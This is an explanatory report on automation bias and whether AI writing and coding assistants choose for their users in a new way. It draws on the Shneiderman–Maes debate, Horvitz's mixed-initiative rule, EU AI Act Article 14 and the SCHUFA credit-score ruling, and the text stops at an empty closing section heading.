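# Software that chooses for its users: whether AI writing and coding assistants differ in kind from earlier tools, and what automation bias shows

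## What it means for software to choose, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is people's tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1990s, in experiments on cockpit computers, and the research later spread to medicine and other fields in which software advises and a person decides. AI writing and coding assistants have now brought the same situation to everyday work. They are built on language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue, and they propose sentences or code for a person to accept, edit or reject. Most earlier software carried out what its user had already decided. It is hard to tell from the tools alone whether the newer ones differ in kind from the older ones or only do more of what some older ones already did. Automation bias offers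 a way to compare them, since people can make the same sort of mistake with an alarm panel, a spelling checker and a chatbot.

Suppose a tenant's heating has failed for the third time in a month, and she writes an email to her landlord in a word processor. She types every word, and the program wraps the lines and saves the file. She alone decides to ask for a repair, to ask for money off the rent, and to be curt.

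Now she writes it in a mail program that suggests the next phrase. She types "Please let me know" and means to continue with "today when the engineer is coming", but the program suggests "if you have any questions" in grey text after the cursor. If she ignores the suggestion, nothing changes. If she accepts it, she has still decided what the email is about, but the software has replaced her demand with a milder closing phrase.

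In the last version, she gives an AI assistant one line: "Write to my landlord, heating broken again, third time this month." The assistant returns a complete, courteous email that asks for a repair within seven days and doesn't mention the rent. She changes a date and sends it. She chose the topic and the recipient, and approved the rest. The software set the seven-day deadline and left out the rent, an omission she may not notice because there is no sentence about it to object to.

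Software "chooses", in this sense, when the user's input allows several results and the program's output determines which one she gets. The software doesn't need wishes or plans to do this.

### How a language model proposes text

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, describe the procedure behind Gmail's next-phrase suggestions. The model takes in the words typed so far, together with the subject line, the message that the user is answering, the date and time, and the user's locale. From these it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, which in the English version held the 50,000 most frequent words, as the next word. The program keeps the likeliest few, attaches each to the text, and runs the model again to get the word after that. At every round it discards all but the best strings, and a string is complete when it reaches a punctuation mark or a length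 limit. Each string carries a score, the logarithm of its probability adjusted for length. In the simplest form of that adjustment, the score of a phrase of n words is

(1/n) × [log P(word 1 | context) + log P(word 2 | context, word 1) + … + log P(word n | context, words 1 to n−1)]

Dividing by n keeps long phrases from almost always losing to short ones, since each added word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Gmail shows the writer only the highest-scoring string, and only if its score exceeds a threshold that the engineers set according to how often they want suggestions to appear. The score measures how probable the wording is, not whether the sentence is true or wise to send.

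An older Google feature, by contrast, could offer only replies from a fixed set. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, which offered whole email replies at one tap and already assisted with 10% of mobile responses in Google's Inbox app. Its makers had selected the set from millions of common messages, according to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017). A model scored the replies, and the user typically saw three. Because people had curated the set, they could remove a bad reply before anyone received it. Nobody can do this for generated text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, strings of five words. Nearly all are nonsense that the model is very unlikely to produce, but there are still far too many sensible ones to read.

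Today's assistants also build their text piece by piece, with much larger models, and their makers influence the result indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, and that developers then refine them, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. So nobody wrote the tenant's seven-day deadline in the way that somebody writes a form letter. It came from patterns in the training text, the preferences of the people who rated earlier outputs, and her own one-line instruction.

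### Four functions, each with its level

The word "assist" can describe both underlining a misspelling and writing a whole email, so a finer scale helps. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from low to high. The researchers meant the scheme to help people decide what to automate and how far, and they held that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it.

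The levels for decisions follow a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan had earlier devised with William Verplank. On the first step, the person does everything. On the second, the machine lists the alternatives; on the third, it narrows them to a few; and on the fourth, it recommends one. On the fifth, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and on the sixth, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. On the seventh, eighth and ninth, the machine acts first and informs the person afterwards: always on the seventh, only when asked on the eighth, and only if its own rules provide for it on the ninth. On the tenth, the person has no part.

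The table applies the scheme to four kinds of software. One or two of the placements are open to argument.

| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler (translates source code into machine instructions) | Low: reads the files that the programmer supplies | High | Low for what the program does, high for how the processor does it | High |
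| Spelling checker | Low: reads the typed text | High: compares each word with a dictionary | Middle: marks a word and lists a few replacements | Low: the writer picks one |
| Autocomplete | Low to middle: typed text, subject line, date, earlier message | High | Middle: one recommendation | Middle: one keystroke inserts it |
| Coding agent (plans and carries out many programming steps) | High: searches files, runs tests | High | High: settles the order and content of the steps | High, with approval at some steps |

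A compiler makes thousands of choices that the programmer never sees, such as which instructions to use and in what order. That is far more than autocomplete makes, yet few people would say a compiler chooses for its user, because the definition of the programming language fixes what the translated program must do. Any translation that does this is acceptable, apart from differences in speed, and any that doesn't is a bug by a standard independent of the compiler. The tenant's one-line instruction doesn't fix the answer in this way, since an email that gives the landlord seven days and one that gives him two both satisfy it. A high level of automation is therefore not enough to make software a chooser in the sense that matters here. The answer must also be one that nothing independent of the software has already settled.

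Coding agents differ from autocomplete mainly because they score high in every column. Bengio and colleagues use the term "scaffolding" for the software added around a model that lets it plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world. A programmer who accepts a suggested line has usually looked at the file it was based on, but one who approves step fourteen of an agent's plan may not have seen the files the agent searched, or known that there was another plan.

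### Automation bias and its neighbours

The definition of automation bias usually comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied cockpit automation together. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes it from a paper by Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and the rule here is roughly that people don't need to check what the machine has already checked.

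Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. A writer who sends "form" for "from" because the spelling checker didn't underline it makes an omission error. A writer who lets the checker replace a client's correctly spelled surname, without looking at the client's letter on the desk, makes a commission error. The tenant could make both. She makes an omission error if she doesn't notice that the rent is missing from her draft because the assistant didn't flag it. If the draft also cites a clause that her lease doesn't contain, and she sends it without checking the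 lease in her drawer, she makes a commission error.

Some people make commission errors because they never look at the other information, and others because they look but discount it in favour of the machine. Skitka's group designed scenario studies to tell these causes apart by making the automated and non-automated information equally salient. A reminder to check may help people who did not look, but will do little for those who looked and trusted the machine anyway.

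Automation bias overlaps with complacency and over-reliance, and some writers don't distinguish them. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. It describes a state of attention, so a complacent operator may, by luck, make no errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review from 2010, treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output more often than its quality justifies, so it describes a rate over many cases. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This usage is now common, but it leaves out how the error arises. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also describe the opposite problem, disuse, in which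 people reject a system that would have improved their performance.

As disuse shows, relying on a good tool is often right. Suppose that a suggestion is wrong with probability p, that an uncaught error wastes L minutes, and that a check takes c minutes and always finds the error. Checking saves time on average only if p × L is greater than c. If a tool errs once in a hundred times and a check takes one minute, the check is worth making only when a mistake would waste more than a hundred minutes. Skipping it otherwise is sensible, but will still lead to an occasional commission error. To judge over-reliance from a count of commission errors, one also has to know how reliable the tool was and how long a check would have taken.

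In Skitka's simulated flight task, participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The gauges were on the same screen, so checking them took only a glance. Following the aid when the gauges contradicted it could therefore hardly count as a reasonable way to save effort. A drafted email or a block of generated code seldom comes with an equally reliable reference to check it against, so it is harder to show that a user made a mistake by accepting it.

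### Three tests for a difference in kind

Neither the four-function scheme nor the definition of automation bias establishes when more automation makes a tool different in kind. The three tests below are this report's own working criteria, and a reader who rejects one may reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

One test of whether a tool differs in kind from earlier ones is whether it makes new types of error possible. Skitka warned that decision aids, which flag, rank or recommend but leave the act to a person, might create new types of human error instead of eliminating the old ones. This is true of commission errors by definition, because without an aid there is no directive to follow. Omission errors need a comparison, because people also miss things unaided. In the flight task, participants with an aid missed more of the unflagged events than participants without one. By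 this test, a difference in kind arrived with decision aids, before language models. To differ in kind from those aids, AI assistants would have to introduce an error that alarms and spelling checkers never made possible. If their users only commit the familiar errors more often, the difference is one of degree.

Another test of whether AI assistants differ in kind from earlier tools is whether the errors people make with them have a different cause, or whether remedies that worked on older tools stop working. If people go wrong with an AI assistant for the same reason as with an alarm panel, because their attention drifts from whatever the machine usually handles well, then the same countermeasures should help about as much as they did before. This comparison requires a remedy that worked on older tools. According to the 2010 review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias,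 so the failure of a training course with chatbot users would not be evidence that chatbots differ in kind.

The remaining test is whether the user has an intention before she sees the output. With a compiler or a spelling checker she does, and she can check the output against it. With a drafted email she may form the intention from the output. For example, she may read "within seven days", find it reasonable, and from then on want seven days. If she then checks the draft against her own wishes, it will pass, whatever it contained.

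Chen and colleagues' evaluation of Smart Compose shows how far the older design was from this. They took emails that people had already written and counted how often a suggestion matched the writer's actual next words. One-word suggestions matched about 85% of the time, but five-word suggestions matched less than half the time (32% to 44%, depending on the model). This method measures how well the software guesses words that the writer would have produced anyway. The tenant's email can't be graded this way because she never wrote her own version.

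People have always found out what they think by writing, and form letters and secretaries' drafts supplied senders with wording long before AI assistants did. So an intention that forms late is not enough to pass the test. Its content has to depend on what the software proposed. Researchers can check for this by giving comparable people different suggestions for the same task, then comparing what they write and what they later say they believe.

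## The 1997 debate on whether software should act for its users

The tenant's assistant gave her a seven-day deadline that she hadn't thought of. In 1997, two researchers publicly debated whether software should make such choices for its users. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, wanted programs to show users the options and let them choose. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted programs to learn what a user liked and then act for her, even "suggesting something that you wouldn't have thought of yourself". *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents excerpts from their debates at two conferences, in January and March.

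### Direct manipulation and the FilmFinder

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style that several successful systems already shared. His paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* defines the style by three principles. The objects and actions of interest stay visible on the screen. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands in an exact syntax. Each operation is fast, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect immediately. Someone who drags a file into the wrong folder, for instance, sees where it has landed and can drag it out again.

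His main example was the FilmFinder, which *Visual Information Seeking using the FilmFinder* (Ahlberg and Shneiderman, 1994) had introduced three years earlier. It shows 1,500 films as coloured points on one screen, with the year along the bottom, popularity in video rentals up the side, and a colour for each type of film. If the user drags a slider to rule out long films, the display changes within a tenth of a second. She can also zoom in on recent and popular titles, or limit the display to one actor's films. The program never recommends a film. Once fewer than 25 remain, it shows their titles, and she can click on one to see a description and the cast.

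Shneiderman argued that a user who sees what each action does comes to understand the program, so she can predict and control it, and can then accept responsibility for the result. Software that adapts itself to her disrupts this process. If a menu changes because the program has classed her as an expert, she has to stop and work out what happened, and she may not know how to get the old menu back or what will change next. He wrote that it would help if the program asked first, but that the question could also interrupt her work.

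He also thought people would notice things no programmer had planned for. One of his displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took far longer. The display also showed odd yellow lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found a group from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge. An aid that flags only late decisions would have missed this group, which is how omission errors arise. But the overview also depended on someone's choice to plot age against days, and the lines might not have appeared with other axes.

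### Delegation and Letizia

Maes listed four ways a software agent differs from ordinary programs. It is personalised, with a record of one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, so it can act without a command. It keeps running while the user does other things, and it adapts as the user's interests change.

Maes argued that people needed such programs because they were overloaded. Twenty years earlier, she said, a computer typically had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. By 1997 computers were connected to a network that changed all the time. The typical user had once been a professional but was now someone who couldn't program a video recorder and had more and more tasks to keep track of. People with too much work delegate some of it, and Maes expected computer users to do the same. Likewise, she said, she would want a mechanic to fix her car's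 engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself.

*Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) set out both positions in writing for the March debate. In that paper, Maes predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation", and that people would no longer exercise complete control or take responsibility for the computer's every move.

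Overload alone doesn't prove that people must delegate. Shneiderman's *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking* (1993) had offered sliders and overviews as a remedy for the same problem. Maes replied in the debate that nobody could visualise the Web this way, because so many people had built it without a common structure. The FilmFinder can chart every film because each has a year and a rental figure, but a web page on scuba diving has no obvious place on such a chart.

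Letizia, one of her examples, dealt with that sort of material. Henry Lieberman, also of the Media Laboratory, designed it and explains how it works in *Autonomous Interface Agents* (1997). The program records the pages a user visits and builds a profile of her interests from words that are common on those pages but rare elsewhere. While she reads, it compares the profile with pages one link away from her current page, then with pages two links away. It shows the best matches in a separate window, which she can ignore. Lieberman often read French pages and jazz pages. If he opened a calendar of events in Boston, Letizia could point him to a French jazz festival a couple of links away.

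Letizia therefore automates the gathering and analysis of information and recommends a page, but the user decides whether to read it. Lieberman thought an agent should suggest rather than act, and that agents worked best where a poor choice did little harm. Another Media Laboratory program, Kasbah, acted for its users. A student could tell it to sell a CD, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months. Kasbah then negotiated with buyers or their agents and settled the price within those limits.

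### The autofocus camera

During the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman already used a kind of agent, his autofocus camera. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with it as they spoke. Shneiderman later found nearly all the slides unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the picture, but Wexelblat didn't know this. He had pointed it at the stage in general, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers.

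Shneiderman, who tells the story beside the transcript, concluded that agents don't always do what people expect and that using them well takes some knowledge. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. Maes, who had named understanding and control as the two problems that designers of agents must solve, could have drawn a different lesson, that a sentence of instruction might have saved the pictures without anyone giving up autofocus.

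The camera chose less than the tenant's assistant did. Wexelblat had already decided to photograph the speakers, and anyone could see from a blurred slide that the camera had chosen wrongly. As with a compiler, the result could be checked against an independent standard, but he could not do so until the event was over.

### What the two conceded

In their rebuttals, Shneiderman and Maes moved closer to each other's positions. Shneiderman said there were two Pattie Maeses, an earlier one who had written of agents as living entities with animated faces and a newer one who had just shown a slide on user understanding and control that he might have written himself. Maes answered that he was quoting her group's separate work on animated characters, but she agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. She also called agents a complement to direct manipulation, not a replacement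 for it, and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like.

Shneiderman and Maes's discussion of Firefly, a recommendation service that Maes had helped to found, showed how little they disagreed about appearances. Shneiderman praised the service and said he couldn't find any agents on its website, only things to click on. Maes replied that an agent was still recording users' preferences and recommending things to them.

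Shneiderman then conceded what he called half a point. He said users want the interface to be predictable, but "below the table" a program can adapt freely. When someone saves a file, the computer decides where on the disk to put the pieces, and the user doesn't need to know because the same file comes back. A car engine likewise adjusts to temperature while the driver presses the pedal. He was willing to put Firefly's method, which used other people's tastes to make recommendations, below the table as well.

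But Firefly doesn't fit Shneiderman's comparisons. How a file is arranged on a disk doesn't matter to the user as long as the file comes back intact, but a different list of recommended films may lead her to watch a different film. A Firefly user could predict that a click would produce recommendations, but not which ones, and she could no more see the films left off the list than she could see the pieces of a file. Shneiderman had therefore conceded most of the argument about whether software chooses for its users.

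He and Maes still disagreed about responsibility. He thought that calling agents intelligent and autonomous encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but didn't see why the problem was "specific to agents as opposed to software in general". So she saw the difference as one of degree, at least on responsibility.

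An audience member asked how these arguments applied to cockpits and medicine, where users make mistakes and time is short. Maes said she worked on problems where errors did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman feared that operators would switch off a helpful system in an emergency because they couldn't predict its behavior, a problem known as disuse. He didn't mention the opposite danger, automation bias.

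### Ordinary software that already chose

Lieberman questioned whether direct manipulation could stay predictable as programs grew. In his 1997 paper, he argued that if every function needs its own command, designers will soon run out of room for new functions. He later added that ordinary software had already become unpredictable. For example, someone who inserts a picture into a Microsoft Word document often can't tell where it will end up. For complicated programs, he preferred to ask whether the behaviour was reasonable, and he thought a program that learned from its user might even become easier to predict.

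His example weakens Shneiderman's standard but doesn't refute it. The user couldn't predict where the picture would go, but she can see that it is in the wrong place, because it is on the screen and she knew where she wanted it. She can then move it.

Software was already choosing for people before language models arrived. Web users in 1997 relied on search engines such as Lycos and AltaVista, which turned a typed word into a list of pages. Lieberman observed that these engines hide the path to a page, so a person who types a query sees only the results and not what they would have passed by following links. The order of the results also matters, because few people read to the end of a long list.

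Recommenders chose what to suggest based on strangers' tastes. MIT News described two from Maes's group, HOMR for music and Webhound for web pages. A new user filled in a survey, and the program compared her answers with everyone else's to find her "nearest neighbors". It then recommended things those people liked, so she might hear of a band she had no intention of looking for.

Some programs acted without asking. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes one that handled email and another that handled meeting invitations. For each new message or invitation, the program looked up the most similar past cases, predicted what the user would do, and computed its confidence in the prediction. It offered a suggestion if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold, it carried out the action, and the user could read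 a report afterwards. The user set both thresholds, and could set them higher for actions that were hard to undo.

Default settings are a more modest example of software choosing for its users. Lieberman noted that application designers usually decide in advance what users will see and what they can do next, and that many of these decisions look arbitrary. Shneiderman's alternative to agents was a better control panel that would let users make such choices themselves. But his own paper suggests that users often don't make them. HyperCard, a program for building linked screens, let people move up from browsing to writing scripts, and he observed that users of complex systems were often content to stay at the first level.

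All this makes it hard to draw a historical line between software that followed instructions and software that chooses. By the mid-1990s, programs were ranking pages, recommending music and answering invitations. But most of them selected from things that already existed, such as a page or a record, which the user could inspect. Composing a new paragraph for the user to sign is a further step, and today's coding agents can both compose and act.

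### Horvitz's rule for acting unasked

In his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz treated the dispute as a problem of estimating what a user probably wants and how bad a mistake would be. He worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, which ran alongside the Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want her calendar. Horvitz's team had trained the model behind this estimate on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the result, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment without asking, which she could then correct and save. If it couldn't identify a day, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing.

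Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Four outcomes are possible, since the program either acts or doesn't, and she either wants the action or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for her. The expected utility of each option is then

Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Not acting: p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

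The program should act when the upper line is greater. To find out when that is, call the gain from a wanted action B, so that B = u(act, wanted) − u(don't act, wanted). Call the loss from an unwanted one C, so that C = u(don't act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). If both are positive, acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, and rearranging gives

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which Horvitz calls p*. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is three times the benefit, the program should act only if the probability that the user wants the action is above 75%.

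The utilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut fills one in | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| LookOut asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Without the option of asking, B is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and C is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so LookOut should act when p is above 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6. Asking is slightly worse than acting when she wants the appointment, but much better when she doesn't. With asking included, comparing each pair of options gives two thresholds. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act without asking when it is above 0.8. Maes and Kozierok had used a similar pair of thresholds, but Horvitz showed how to derive them from the values assigned to the outcomes.

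The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an interruption then does more harm. It falls when she is in a hurry, because doing the job herself is a greater burden. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with a long message before the program offered help. LookOut came with default utilities, so here too the designers' choice applied unless users changed it.

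The rule can account for automation bias, but only if the designer lowers the utility of unwanted actions to reflect it. Suppose the user saves half of the unwanted appointments without reading them, and each of these has a utility of 0 because it leaves a false entry in her calendar. The average utility of an unwanted action then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. A designer who assumes that users catch every bad guess will therefore let the program act too often.

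Horvitz's rule also assumes that the user has a goal before the program acts, and that the program's task is to estimate it. This suits LookOut, since a person reading about a meeting usually knows whether she wants it in her calendar. The assumption fits the tenant's email less well, because she wanted an email but had no wish about the deadline. If reading the draft gives her one, p depends on whether the program acts, and a program that learns from what its users accept would count her approval as a correct guess.

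## How European law separates AI from earlier software and advice from decisions

Horvitz left it to designers to decide how sure a program must be before it acts for someone. European lawmakers have since made two legal distinctions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, separates AI systems from other software. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that a machine makes about a person without human involvement. A program can therefore count as ordinary software under the AI Act and still make decisions covered by the GDPR's restrictions.

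### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain one by one. The system runs on machines, works with some autonomy by design, and may adapt after release, though it doesn't have to. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it "infers" from what it is given how to produce its outputs. These may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content such as text, and they can affect a physical or virtual environment.

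Most of these elements exclude very little. A system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, as even a compiler does. The Act therefore separates AI from earlier software mainly by whether a system infers. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A system infers, in the Act's sense, if its makers built it with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

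The European Commission's guidelines classify as AI spam filters trained on labelled emails, language models, and early expert systems for medical diagnosis. They exclude ordinary spreadsheets, database searches, sales dashboards that recommend nothing, a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula, and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

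Expert systems are hard to classify. People wrote all their rules, which seems to exclude them, but the same recital includes knowledge-based methods. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the February draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples and thought the guidelines had magnified the recital's contradictions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines would leave the people who need them no wiser. The version that the Commission adopted in July 2025 still includes expert systems and excludes systems that follow fixed rules written by people.

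Spelling checkers, which the guidelines don't mention, are a good test of the distinction. A checker that underlines any word not on its list, and offers the listed words that differ from it by the fewest letters, is probably not an AI system, because it applies fixed rules that people wrote, as the chess program does. A checker that uses a language model is an AI system. If the tenant types "recieve", both underline it and offer "receive", so she can't tell from that which kind she has. If she types "form" for "from", only the language model is likely to catch it, because "form" is on the other checker's list. A grammar checker built from linguists' hand-written rules is harder to classify, because the Commission counts classical language processing based on grammatical knowledge as AI, although people wrote those rules too.

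The law therefore separates AI from earlier software mainly by how its makers built it, and hardly at all by how much they left for the user to choose. It also counts some software older than language models as AI. Horvitz's LookOut looks much like the Commission's spam filter, since both learned from example messages, and it would probably have qualified in 1999. A cockpit alarm with fixed thresholds would not qualify, even though a pilot can rely on it too much.

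### Article 14 and the systems it covers

Being an AI system has few legal consequences by itself. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the AI Act. The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Commission has estimated at 5–15% of those on the EU market (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its makers intend it for a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

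Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that people may trust the output automatically or too much, a tendency called automation bias in the article. This requirement applies particularly to systems that supply information or recommendations to human decision-makers. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the Act's history to explain why it names only this one.

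Most writing and coding assistants fall outside Article 14 because it covers only high-risk systems, and that classification depends on a system's intended use. Drafting emails and completing functions are not listed as high-risk uses, but an assistant adapted to rank job applicants would have a listed use. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the criteria for high risk don't include whether a system's design encourages automation bias.

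Even in a listed area, a provider can avoid the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk. Recital 53, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the example of a tool that improves the language of documents already drafted. Such a tool qualifies because it only adds a layer to work a person has completed. This reasoning fits a grammar checker that a recruiter runs over her finished assessment of a candidate, but not an assistant that writes the assessment from one line of notes, since there is no completed human work to improve.

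Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exemption because providers judge for themselves, before launch, whether they qualify. A recruiter may over-rely on a tool meant only to support her judgement, but if the provider has classed it as low-risk, Article 14 doesn't apply.

Other parts of the Act do apply to assistants. Providers of systems that generate text have transparency duties, and employers whose staff use an assistant must take measures to support their "AI literacy". A 2026 amendment adds that employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

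Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Six days before that date, the Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their makers change the design significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

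### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank could seemingly avoid the article by having a clerk sign each refusal.

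SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks and other clients with credit scores. A score uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

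The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. Article 22 also requires a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes how much the ruling relies on that finding.

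The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be unable to enforce their right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA could refuse to give it because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't give it because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked. By treating the score as the decision, the Court placed the duty on the company that had the information. It also made such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, and left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided a valid one.

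### When people nearly always follow the advice

After SCHUFA, a company can't make its output advice just by calling it that, because what recipients do with the output also matters. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, and another weighs the score against payslips and an interview, the same score may be a decision at the first bank and advice at the second. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a suggestion of whom to hire is a recommendation if people will evaluate it and a decision if it takes effect automatically.

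A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that people draw strongly on a score. Suppose a clerk refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If she would have refused 95 of them from their files alone, the score made little difference. If she would have refused only 40, it changed the outcome for at least 57 people. The Court set no percentage and had no such comparison before it. Researchers studying automation bias can make this comparison by giving comparable people the same case, some with the machine's advice and some without.

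The reasoning might also apply to writing assistants. The tenant's own email raises no issue under Article 22, which protects people from decisions about them. But her landlord might be a housing association whose clerk has an AI assistant draft replies to tenants' compensation claims and sends nearly all of them unread. A draft rejecting her claim would then look much like OQ's score. Courts would still have to decide whether the ruling, which concerned a probability that one company passed to another, also covers a text drafted and sent within a single organisation.

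Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's software is unlikely to meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). If they are right, software that is not AI under the Act still made an automated decision about OQ under the GDPR. An AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness, by contrast, counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, so Article 14 of the Act will cover it.

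### The British test

The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament has replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* describes the new rules as relaxing a near-total ban. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review, adds that the review must be timely, competent and more than token.

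The Court of Justice looked at how much the outcome depended on the score, while the British wording focuses on what the person did. The two tests usually give the same result. A clerk who clicks "refuse" three seconds after a low score appears has made no meaningful contribution, and the score has determined the result. The tests could give different results for a clerk who reads the whole file, sees a steady income and no debts, and refuses anyway because she trusts the score more than the file. Despite this commission error, her involvement may well count as meaningful in Britain, but on the SCHUFA reasoning the outcome still depended on the score. Much depends on how British courts use the reference to profiling. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, contains parallel provisions on law enforcement, under which ministers may also specify by regulation which cases count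 as meaningful involvement.

### Whether naming the bias can reduce it

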